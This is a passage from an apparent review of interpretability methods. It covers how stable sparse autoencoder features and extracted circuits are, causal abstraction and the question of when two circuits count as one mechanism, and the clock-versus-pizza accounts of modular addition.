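| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold per feature | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
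| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The SAE types that reconstruct activations better are less stable here. Paulo and Belrose also found standard SAEs more consistent than TopK ones, but Song and colleagues found the reverse. Their standard SAE had many rarely active features, which may have lowered its average consistency.

Unstable features matter less to the model than stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. Removing the unstable features still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11% for stable ones. Word fragments vary between languages, so the features that make two languages look different may be among the least reproducible.

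Although the unstable features differed individually across seeds, together they occupied much the same subspace, a limited set of directions within the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a learned feature for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because different runs divided the plane differently. Two analyses could therefore list different features while describing the same part of the model's activity. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

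In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stability disappeared, but automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. A high-scoring description is therefore no evidence that a feature will reappear.

Studies that compare languages or wordings usually analyse both conditions with the same SAE. Differences between the conditions then can't come from the SAE's training seed, but a different seed could change the overlap score. Repeating the comparison with SAEs trained with different seeds would show how much the score varies. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pool the features from many runs and build an SAE from those that reappear most often. After brief further training, this SAE reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one.

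Seeds are a greater problem when researchers compare two models, because each model needs its own dictionary (set of features). Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed, so agreement among them may overstate how reproducible their features are.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

Researchers also have to choose how many features an SAE has. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any size gives a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic (no feature can be divided further). They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features.

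Their first method, stitching, adds features from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the smaller SAE was missing that information. If it rises, the smaller SAE already represented the information and the reconstruction now includes it twice, so the researchers swap the overlapping features instead. A cosine similarity of 0.7 roughly separated the two cases. In the SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had no counterpart in the SAE with 768, including one for the phrase "make sure".

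Larger SAEs also combine features that smaller ones keep apart. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn these six features and activate two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn all nine combinations and activate only one, which is sparser but adds no information.

To test for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE that takes the decoder vectors of another SAE as its data. It approximated each of 49,152 features using about four of 2,304 more basic ones, and explained 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people. The more basic features resembled those of an ordinary SAE similar in size to the meta-SAE.

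Whether two languages share a feature can depend on this choice. Suppose an activation has three numbers, one for plural, one for English and one for Spanish. A plural English noun gives (1, 1, 0) and a singular one gives (0, 1, 0). A plural Spanish noun gives (1, 0, 1) and a singular one gives (0, 0, 1).

A small SAE learns one feature for each number. A larger one adds "English plural", with direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), and "Spanish plural", with direction (0.71, 0, 0.71). Both reconstruct every activation exactly, but the larger SAE needs one active feature for a plural noun instead of two, so training for sparsity favours it. The circuit for agreement consists of the features whose activation changes when a singular noun replaces a plural one:

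| | Small SAE | Larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Active on a plural English noun | plural, English | English plural |
| Active on a singular English noun | English | English |
| Active on a plural Spanish noun | plural, Spanish | Spanish plural |
| Active on a singular Spanish noun | Spanish | Spanish |
| English circuit | plural | English plural, English |
| Spanish circuit | plural | Spanish plural, Spanish |
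| Jaccard index | 1 | 0 |

The model is the same in both columns, and any later component that uses the first of the three numbers receives the same value in both languages. The connection would be visible in the decoder vectors, since each of the larger SAE's two plural features has a similarity of 0.71 with the small SAE's "plural". A researcher could therefore check a low overlap by mapping the features back to a smaller SAE or by decomposing them with a meta-SAE.

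Real SAEs don't necessarily divide concepts by language. Lindsey and colleagues found many features that were active in English, French and Chinese, even in a very large transcoder.

### Absorption

A larger SAE may also divide a concept unevenly. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word in Gemma-2-2B. Some letters were simply split, for example into separate features for words starting with "L" and "l". In other cases, a feature had gaps. For example, one was active on most words starting with "S" but not on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead.

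The feature for "short" was representing the letter S in place of the main S feature. The S component of its direction was about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. When the researchers removed that component, the "short" feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling answer.

Chanin and colleagues call this absorption and attribute it to the pressure for sparsity. Because "short" always starts with S, a single feature can represent both the word and its first letter. They reproduced the effect in artificial data by making one feature occur only when another did, and proved that absorption lowers the training loss in that case. Absorption appeared in all of the several hundred SAEs they tested, and more often in larger and sparser ones. Their tests on language models covered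 only first letters, so they don't show how often absorption affects grammatical features.

If it does, a shared feature could look specific to one language. Suppose English is so common in the training text that the larger SAE above learns an "English plural" feature but no "Spanish plural" feature. The general plural feature would then be active on Spanish plurals but not English ones. A score such as LAPE, which measures how unevenly a feature is active across languages, could select it as a Spanish feature, although its direction represents plural in both languages.

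### What the reconstruction leaves out

The example assumed that both SAEs reconstruct the activation perfectly, but real SAEs leave an error. In the GPT-2 experiments by Leask and colleagues, the mean squared error fell from 2.72 with 768 features to 1.14 with 98,304. The largest SAE had 128 features for each dimension of the residual stream, and its error was still 42% of the smallest SAE's.

An SAE's error also depends on the text. The error of the SAE with 768 features rose from 2.70 on inputs where the "make sure" feature of the next larger SAE was inactive to 3.29 where it was active. The larger SAE's error rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. If an SAE lacks a feature that matters in Spanish but has the corresponding one for English, the Spanish information ends up in the error, and the Spanish circuit looks smaller than it is.

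Some researchers add the error to the circuit as a single extra part, which creates a different problem. The error then counts as a shared part even if its vectors in the two languages are completely different. Suppose two circuits have nine features each and share six, so their Jaccard index is 6/12, or 0.50. Including the error in both raises the index to 7/13, or 0.54. The index would be the same even if the error accounted for 10% of the effect on the answer in one language and 60% in the other. Reporting the share of the effect that passes through the error, separately for each condition, would show whether the features explain both equally well.

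These experiments concern SAEs. Transcoder features may depend on seed and size in similar ways, since their training also rewards sparsity.

### Neurons as a fixed set of units

Neurons avoid all of these problems, because a model has one set of them, which needs no separate training. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) dispute the usual objection that circuits made of neurons are too large and too hard to interpret. They compared neurons with SAE features on four forms of English subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For each form, they used 300 pairs of prompts to select the circuit's parts and 40 other pairs to test the circuit.

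When Arora and colleagues counted the hidden values inside the MLP blocks as neurons, their circuits were about 100 times smaller than when they counted the values that the blocks write to the residual stream. They think this is because the nonlinear function acts on each hidden value separately, which gives individual hidden values a special status that the output values lack. Hanna and colleagues used the output values when they found low neuron overlap between nearly all tasks, so their result may not apply to hidden values.

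When Arora and colleagues scored the units with integrated gradients, circuits of neurons still had to be slightly larger than circuits of features. With RelP, the difference disappeared. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference for the right verb almost perfectly, and removing them eliminated almost all of that preference.

Lindsey and colleagues had used transcoder features to study how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, and neurons also gave a similar account. Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons and picked out by hand 23 with informative descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as the features, such as one for Texas and one for naming a capital, even though the model was different. Scaling the value of a single neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 such questions. But changing the neurons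 in the "state" group did not change the model's top answer. They also say that the full circuits contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Li and Subramani found low neuron reuse, a median of 3.9% under EAP-IG, which seems to conflict with these results. But they tested whether the same neurons recurred from prompt to prompt, while Arora and colleagues averaged the scores over many prompts of one form and tested whether the highest-scoring neurons could do the task. A neuron for the word "secretaries" could raise a circuit's average score without ever appearing when the subject is "athlete".

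The circuits also differed in size. In Gemma-2-2B, the top 10% of neurons for a prompt is about 24,000, more than 100 times as many as Arora and colleagues needed. Most of these may matter very little, and their ranking could change from prompt to prompt while the top 200 stay the same. Li and Subramani also found low reuse in smaller circuits, but their smallest still had about 2,400 neurons per prompt. Measuring the reuse of the top 200 neurons on agreement prompts would test this explanation directly.

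### Several valid circuits in one network

A fixed set of units doesn't guarantee a unique circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit, and 85 of them reproduced its answers perfectly.

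They then looked for sequences of logic gates that could explain each circuit, and found an average of 536 per circuit that fitted the neurons' values. They also started from two different algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons whose values corresponded to each algorithm's intermediate steps. Both algorithms passed the test of swapping those values between inputs, at 159 different places in total.

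The median number of combinations of a circuit and an explanation rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. If researchers extracted one circuit for each of two conditions, they could get two different circuits out of the 85 even if the network computed the answer the same way in both conditions.

Méloux and colleagues note that these toy networks are very different from language models. The number of explanations fell when they trained one network on up to four tasks at once, so a model that has to do many things may have fewer alternative explanations. But small size alone doesn't explain the result, because they also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

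Components may be easier to identify than edges. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a blog post about another toy network, tests candidate circuits by swapping activations inside and outside them. The tests identified one set of nodes, but every way of connecting those nodes that the post examined scored the same. Similarly, components reappeared more reliably than edges in the split-half comparisons by Feldhus and colleagues.

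### New prompts and new settings

In language models, part of the variation comes from the choice of prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated circuit extraction on 100 datasets resampled with replacement from the original prompts. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, subject-verb agreement and choosing a later year. On IOI in GPT-2 small, they also measured the exact effect of patching every edge on each prompt, and found that an edge's effect varied widely between prompts. Gradient methods such as EAP added further noise, and the cut-off turned small changes in the scores into different circuits.

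Suppose two edges have true average scores of 0.050 and 0.045, and each edge's score varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 1,000 prompts, each average has a standard error of about 0.006, which is larger than the gap between them. If the errors are independent, the weaker edge will rank higher in about 29% of samples. When the cut-off keeps only the higher-ranked of the two, this swap changes the circuit even though the model hasn't changed. With 100,000 prompts the swap would almost never happen, so an edge's score can vary a lot between prompts and still have a reliable average.

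A better scoring method can reduce the noise too. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* proposes a variant of EAP-IG called CEAP. Both methods move the input from the corrupted to the clean prompt in $K$ steps. If $a^k$ is an activation after $k$ steps and $g_k$ is the gradient there, the scores are

$$I_{\text{EAP-IG}} = \frac{a^K-a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k, \qquad I_{\text{CEAP}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a^{k+1}-a^k)$$

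EAP-IG weights every step equally, while CEAP weights each step by how far the activation moved. Suppose an activation rises by 0.9 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 0, and by 0.1 in the second, where the gradient is 10. EAP-IG gives 5 and CEAP gives 1, which is the actual change in the metric if the gradient is constant within each step. In tests on four models, CEAP's circuits from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's.

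The same study found that, in GPT-2 small, circuits for single agreement prompts formed two groups according to the sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. Averaging over more prompts can't remove this difference, because the model uses different edges for each template.

The method also affects how well a circuit reproduces. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) treats a circuit as the product of eight choices, including the corrupted prompts, the ablation method, the metric, the size and the unit. At a fixed size, its circuits were more stable than random ones (instability of 0.27 versus 0.42), but they hardly agreed in function, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.015. The study covers only one model and one task. In the Pythia experiments, by contrast, a circuit extracted from one sample of prompts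 was almost exactly as accurate on another, even when many of the edges had changed.

High overlap between repeated extractions can also be misleading. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports a Jaccard index of 0.78 to 0.80 between two circuits extracted from the same model with only the extraction seed changed. Random circuits of the same size scored 0.75 to 0.77, so the repeated extractions overlapped only slightly more than chance would produce. The ranking of the parts reproduced better, with an agreement of 0.86 to 0.88, above the level for shuffled rankings.

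## Arguments about which level of description an identity claim needs

Even if repeating an analysis shows that a difference between two circuits is stable, researchers still have to decide whether that difference makes them two mechanisms. For example, the circuits might connect the same heads in different ways. Philosophers of science have argued about the same problem in brains, and interpretability researchers have since formalized it mathematically.

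### Describing function and mechanism equally finely

Philosophers call a function multiply realisable if different mechanisms can perform it. Hilary Putnam's example is hunger, which people and octopuses seem to share although their brains are very different. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale (1999), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, object that such examples describe the function coarsely and the brain finely. Human and octopus hunger look like one state only if we ignore many differences between them, and the two brains might also look alike if described as coarsely.

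The objection applies to circuits too. "Picks the right name" is a coarse description of what a model does on IOI, while a list of edges is a fine description of how it does it. The experiments by Chen and colleagues partly test the objection. Their least similar IOI circuits shared more edges when they had to match all of the model's next-token probabilities than when they only had to favour the right name. A finer description of the behaviour therefore removed some of the variety, as Bechtel and Mundale would expect, but about two-thirds of the combined edges still appeared in only one circuit.

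Carl Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and Natural Kinds*, doubts that there is a neutral level at which to compare mechanisms. One rule for classifying things is to split a category if two mechanisms underlie it and to merge two categories if they share a mechanism. But to apply the rule, researchers must already know whether two mechanisms are the same, and Craver argues that the answer depends partly on the researchers' purposes.

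GPT-2 Medium's circuits for IOI and for naming the colour of an object illustrate Craver's point. Both end with heads that copy the answer, so someone who wants to explain the copying has reason to treat them as one mechanism. But someone explaining the model's errors on colours has to treat them as different, because some heads that steer attention in IOI did not do so in the colour task. Once the purpose is fixed, experiments can show whether a particular difference matters to it, so the choice isn't arbitrary.

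Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro (2016) argue for a stricter condition in *The Multiple Realization Book*, that two systems perform a function in different ways only if the differences between them contribute to that function. In Shapiro's example, steel and aluminium corkscrews of the same design don't remove corks in different ways, because the metal makes no relevant difference. By this standard, the copying circuits for rare and common words are one mechanism, since transfer tests showed that the edges found in only one or two conditions add almost nothing to accuracy. The parts of a vision-language model that process images and those that process text are different mechanisms, because swapping them destroyed the behaviour.

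*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Aaron Mueller, Jannik Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the units researchers use to describe models, recommends choosing the unit to suit the goal of the study. This is close to Craver's advice. For example, someone who wants to correct Spanish verbs with an intervention developed on English needs to know which direction a head writes, because a head used in both languages might write a different direction in each. The advice is less helpful when two units both suit the goal and give opposite answers.

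### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction gives a precise meaning to the claim that a network carries out an algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes the network and the algorithm each as a causal model. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the others. An intervention overrides a rule, for example by fixing a variable at a chosen value.

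To connect the two models, the researcher assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of variables in the network, along with a function that translates the group's values into values of the algorithm's variable. This assignment is an alignment. The algorithm $\mathcal{H}$ is a constructive abstraction of the network $\mathcal{L}$ if

$$\tau(\text{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

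for every network intervention $i$ that has a counterpart in the algorithm. "Solve" gives the values of all variables after the intervention, $\tau$ translates the network's state into the algorithm's, and $\omega$ translates the intervention. The equation requires the same result whether the researcher intervenes on the network and then translates, or translates first and then intervenes on the algorithm.

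*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and compares the results. The paper gives a small network that solves the task when the objects are numbers. Two of its hidden units compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. Both are zero when the first two numbers are equal, and exactly one is positive when they differ, so together the units correspond to the algorithm's variable "the first pair matches".

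The researcher can test this with an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a predicted result. On the input (1, 1, 0, 0), both pairs match and the answer is "true". The researcher then gives the two units the values they take on (1, 0, 0, 0), where the first pair differs. With one matching pair and one that differs, the algorithm predicts "false". Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps on which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

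In these terms, two conditions use the same mechanism if both realise the same high-level model under a stated mapping. A model of subject-verb agreement might have a single intermediate variable, the number of the subject. In the earlier example, head A supplies that number in English and head B supplies it in Spanish, so the two circuits realise the same high-level model. The claim is stronger if one mapping works for both languages, so that copying "plural" from an English prompt into a Spanish run changes the Spanish verb. Ferrando and Costa-jussà came close to this test when they added a direction found in English to a head's output on Spanish prompts.

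*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions doesn't show which part of the network represents which variable. A claim that the same heads carry out the same step in two languages therefore needs an alignment, which supplies this information.

### How coarse the high-level model should be

A high-level model can be so coarse that every comparison succeeds. If its only variables are the input and output, any two circuits that give the same answers realise it. At the other extreme, a model with a variable for every neuron would count almost any two circuits as different.

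Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that every alignment combines three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable. These operations can also describe the usual units of analysis. Treating an MLP block as one component merges all its neurons into one variable. Counting a head as shared regardless of the signal it receives merges those signals into one value. In the ACC++ study of IOI, one copying head in GPT-2 small received very different signals for the two name orders, so whether the orders share a mechanism depends on whether the researcher merges those signals.

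Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues cite a principle from the philosopher Stephen Yablo for deciding when to merge signals. It holds that the description of a cause should be as specific as the effect requires. If a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target, it would be misleading to call the crimson the cause, because the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. By this principle, a researcher can merge two signals if the head would copy the same name on receiving either one, but should keep them separate if exchanging them changes the answer.

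*Quantifying Causal Emergence Shows That Macro Can Beat Micro* (Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, 2013) offers a way to measure which level of description is better. The measure, effective information, is the average amount that a system's present state reveals about its next state when an experimenter sets the present state at random, with every state equally likely.

A coarser description of a system can have more effective information than a finer one. For example, a system with four states might move from states 1, 2 and 3 to one of those three at random, and from state 4 only to itself. If the four present states are equally likely, so are the four next states, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the present state reduces this to an average of 1.19 bits, because $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, remain in three cases out of four and none in the fourth. Effective information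 is the difference, 0.81 bits. If states 1 to 3 count as one state, the system has two states that each lead back to themselves, and the effective information is 1 bit.

A language model's forward pass has no such randomness, but a deterministic system can show the same effect if several states lead to the same result. If states 1, 2 and 3 all lead to state 1, the values are again 0.81 and 1 bit. Redundant routes through a network may be such a case, which would favour describing them as one mechanism.

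However, the measure depends on the assumption that every state is equally likely, and a real model never reaches most combinations of activations. It also compares descriptions of one system, so it could favour heads for English and features for Spanish without showing how to compare the two.

### The objection that any network implements any algorithm

Researchers testing for causal abstraction first transform a layer's activations with an invertible function, called an alignment map, because networks seldom store one variable in its own set of neurons. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that causal abstraction becomes trivial if any alignment map is allowed. Under five assumptions, for any network and any algorithm that solves its task, there is a map under which the network counts as implementing that algorithm.

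The main assumption is that each layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart. A complex enough map can then recover the input from the activations and compute the algorithm's intermediate values. A second assumption is that, for every possible answer, each layer has an activation that produces it, so the map can also write back an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. The other assumptions are that the inputs can be listed, and that the network solves the task and is big enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

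Geiger, Harding and Icard show with a small example how a transformation can create an algorithm. One circuit checks whether the first pair matches and stores the result in $D_1$. Separately, it computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, stores it in $D_2$ and outputs it. The circuit never checks the second pair by itself, and $D_1$ has no effect on the output. But the statement "$D_1$ equals $D_2$" is true exactly when the second pair matches. If a researcher treats that statement as a variable, the circuit realises the algorithm that checks the pairs separately.

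Sutter and colleagues also showed that maps of this kind can be learned. They compared using the neurons unchanged, applying a linear map that only rotates or reflects the activations, and applying a nonlinear map made of a small invertible neural network. In a three-layer network trained on the matching-pairs task, the linear map worked well in early layers and much less well in the third, while the nonlinear map was nearly perfect in every layer. The nonlinear map also reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

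They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters for IOI, and only the two largest had learned the task. The nonlinear map aligned models of all four sizes with an algorithm for IOI, and the alignment was perfect for randomly initialised models. For the 410M model, the linear map's accuracy rose during training roughly as the model's own accuracy did.

Leaving open how an algorithm maps onto a circuit undermines any claim that two mechanisms are the same. If any mapping is allowed, an English circuit and a Spanish circuit would both realise every algorithm that gives the right answers, so a researcher could report one shared mechanism or two different ones. Even allowing only simple mappings doesn't always give a unique answer, as Méloux and colleagues found with XOR in toy networks.

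### Restricting the mapping, or testing it on new inputs

One reply is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues suggest this where there is reason to think the network encodes the relevant features linearly, but leave the decision to each case. In their own experiments, the linear map's score sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so the map may have learned some of the task itself. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear alignment maps can also connect causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable the researcher was looking for. In one of its tasks, the maps could make the subject's gender appear to control the verb's number. Maps restricted to rotating the activations avoided some of these false results but failed on tasks that need more flexibility.

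Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that implementation in this sense is easy to achieve. They define it relative to a chosen class of mappings and argue that a minimal notion of implementation is still useful, because researchers can use it to work out how to control the network. But they don't think every true claim of implementation explains much. A good explanation should let researchers predict what the system will do on untried inputs, and a contrived mapping is unlikely to do so.

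An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. The nonlinear map had low accuracy when the names in the IOI test prompts differed from those used to fit it, probably because it had memorised relations that held for particular names. The problem had not shown up on new prompts that reused the names used for fitting, so a fair test has to change something that the proposed algorithm ignores.

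Geiger, Harding and Icard also point out that the mappings were hard to learn in practice, but the evidence only partly supports this. On the matching-pairs task, all the maps stayed near 50% for the algorithm that copies the first object into an intermediate variable, but the nonlinear maps worked almost perfectly for the other two algorithms.

Researchers can apply the generalisation test across languages or wordings. For example, they can fit the mapping on English prompts and then use it, unchanged, to intervene on Spanish ones. A memorised mapping should fail. Success would be good evidence that the two languages share both an algorithm and an encoding. Failure could mean that Spanish uses a different algorithm, or that it uses the same algorithm in different heads or directions. To tell which, researchers would fit a second mapping on Spanish and test it on new Spanish words.

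*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes how Llama-3.1-8B reuses one compact set of parts for ordinary addition and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. The two tasks differ in much more than wording, so the reuse suggests that the parts carry out addition in general, which supports the claim that both tasks use the same mechanism. The paper also cautions that researchers who speak of "the" feature for a concept often group several representations with slightly different contents and roughly the same role.

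### Comparing circuits in separately trained models

Separately trained models have no parts in common, so a researcher must decide which parts correspond before computing an overlap score. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott asks what a claim about heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of one model could mean for another model, or even for the same model retrained from a new random seed.

Trott proposes five respects in which circuits in two models can correspond:

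- Functional: removing them changes behaviour in similar ways.
- Developmental: they appear at similar points in training.
- Positional: they sit at similar depths.
- Relational: their parts are connected to one another, and to the rest of the model, in similar ways.
- Configurational: their weights have similar properties.

Trott tested part of the scheme on heads that attend to the preceding token, in Pythia models of four sizes with nine random seeds each. Among models of the same size, the heads appeared at very similar times across seeds. Larger models developed them earlier and faster. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), the paper the post is based on, concludes that when these heads develop is more constrained than where they sit in the model. But Trott measured only where the heads attend and didn't remove any, so the study doesn't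 test functional correspondence.

The five criteria can conflict, and Trott gives no rule for combining them, though Trott considers function the most important. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) takes a more formal approach and compares circuits through simplified representations defined by causal abstraction. It too finds that the mapping between a detailed model and a simplified one is not unique.

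### A test case in modular addition

Small networks trained on modular addition show how much an identity claim depends on the level of description. The task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, as on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Researchers have described the same networks as implementing two algorithms and as implementing a single one.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (*The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. The networks usually placed the numbers on circles, with the number $a$ at angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/59$ and $k$ is a whole number, the frequency, that each circle has its own value of. The researchers concluded that a network with ordinary attention adds the two angles, as a clock does. A network with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight, instead takes the midpoint between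 the two points and finds which slice of the circle it falls in. They called this second method the pizza algorithm.

On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The clock algorithm adds the angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, where 1 is. The midpoint of the two points is at 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. The numbers 6 and 7 also add up to 1, and their midpoint is at 195°, close to the edge. Both midpoints are on the same line through the centre, which identifies the answer as 1. The midpoint method fails for opposite numbers, because 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, but a different sum.

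The two methods predict different logits for a candidate answer $c$:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

For the inputs 10 and 3, the clock formula gives the right answer a value of 1 and the pizza formula gives it 0.26. For 6 and 7, the values are 1 and 0.97. When Zhong and colleagues kept a single circle in the network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's logits and the clock formula explained 75%. They also scored how little the logit of the right answer depends on the difference between the inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1 where a higher score means less dependence. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary network scored 0.85.

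McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both methods are versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us recover a sum modulo 91 from its remainders modulo 7 and 13. If those remainders are 3 and 10, the sum modulo 91 must be 10.

The networks do something similar with overlapping groups of numbers. With modulus 67, a neuron with frequency 11 responds almost equally to numbers that are 6 apart. If the right answer scores 1 at this frequency, the number 6 above it scores 0.996, which is hardly distinguishable. At frequency 5 the same wrong answer scores −0.95, so adding the two frequencies separates them easily. McCracken and colleagues prove that a few random frequencies are enough. For modulus $n$, the right answer beats every other by more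 than a fraction $\delta$ of the maximum score, with probability at least $\rho$, if the number of frequencies $m$ satisfies

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, five frequencies are enough for a modulus of 59, and 13 are enough for a modulus of one million. In the experiments, the number of learned frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus for clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention.

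McCracken and colleagues grant that the detailed circuits can be very different, so they don't disagree with Zhong and colleagues about circuits. Their claim is informative because some networks that solve the task don't fit the template. A one-layer network without attention or learned embeddings uses about half as many frequencies as the modulus, far more than the logarithm of the modulus. Zhong and colleagues also found networks whose numbers don't lie on circles.

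Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make a stronger claim. They say that the two kinds of network are alike even in their representations, and that the clock method doesn't arise naturally in practice. Their unit is the group of all hidden neurons with the same frequency. The input to each neuron is approximately $\cos(\theta_a + \phi_L) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi_R)$, where $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the angles of the two numbers. If the shifts $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are equal, with common value $\phi$, this becomes

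$$\cos\phi\,(\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b) - \sin\phi\,(\sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b)$$

Every neuron in the group then depends on the same two numbers, which are twice the coordinates of the pizza midpoint. If the shifts are independent, the group depends on four numbers and its activity forms a torus, the surface of a ring. The neurons do not receive the sum of the angles in either case.

They checked this on a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in a group's inputs, and the points formed the same disc. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, ordinary and constant attention gave nearly the same distribution of shifts.

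| Study | What it compares | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Formulas for the logits, and how they depend on the two inputs | Two algorithms |
| McCracken and colleagues | Groups of numbers that activate neurons, and how frequencies combine | One abstract algorithm, with different circuits |
| Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues | The joint activity of all neurons with one frequency | One algorithm, with equivalent representations |

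Changing the level of description can reconcile the first two conclusions, but not the first and third. Zhong and colleagues say that ordinary attention adds the angles before the hidden neurons receive them, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found no sign of this in the neurons' inputs. But Zhong and colleagues' measurements of the logits differ sharply between the two networks, so something in the later computation or in the combination of frequencies must differ too.

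Later papers use both accounts. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) treats the clock and the pizza as distinct solutions, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) mentions both the distinction and the attempt to unify the two solutions. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) assumes the clock account in a multilingual version of the task, where separate vocabularies refer to the same numbers.

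The best description also depends on what a researcher wants to predict. The abstract algorithm is enough to estimate how many frequencies a network will need for a larger modulus, because the estimate is the same for a clock and a pizza. But the difference between them matters for predicting what happens when most of the circles are removed. With three circles left, Zhong and colleagues' pizza network was right on 91.4% of inputs and their clock network on 100%. With one circle left, the pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and its errors depended on the difference between the two numbers, as the pizza formula predicts.
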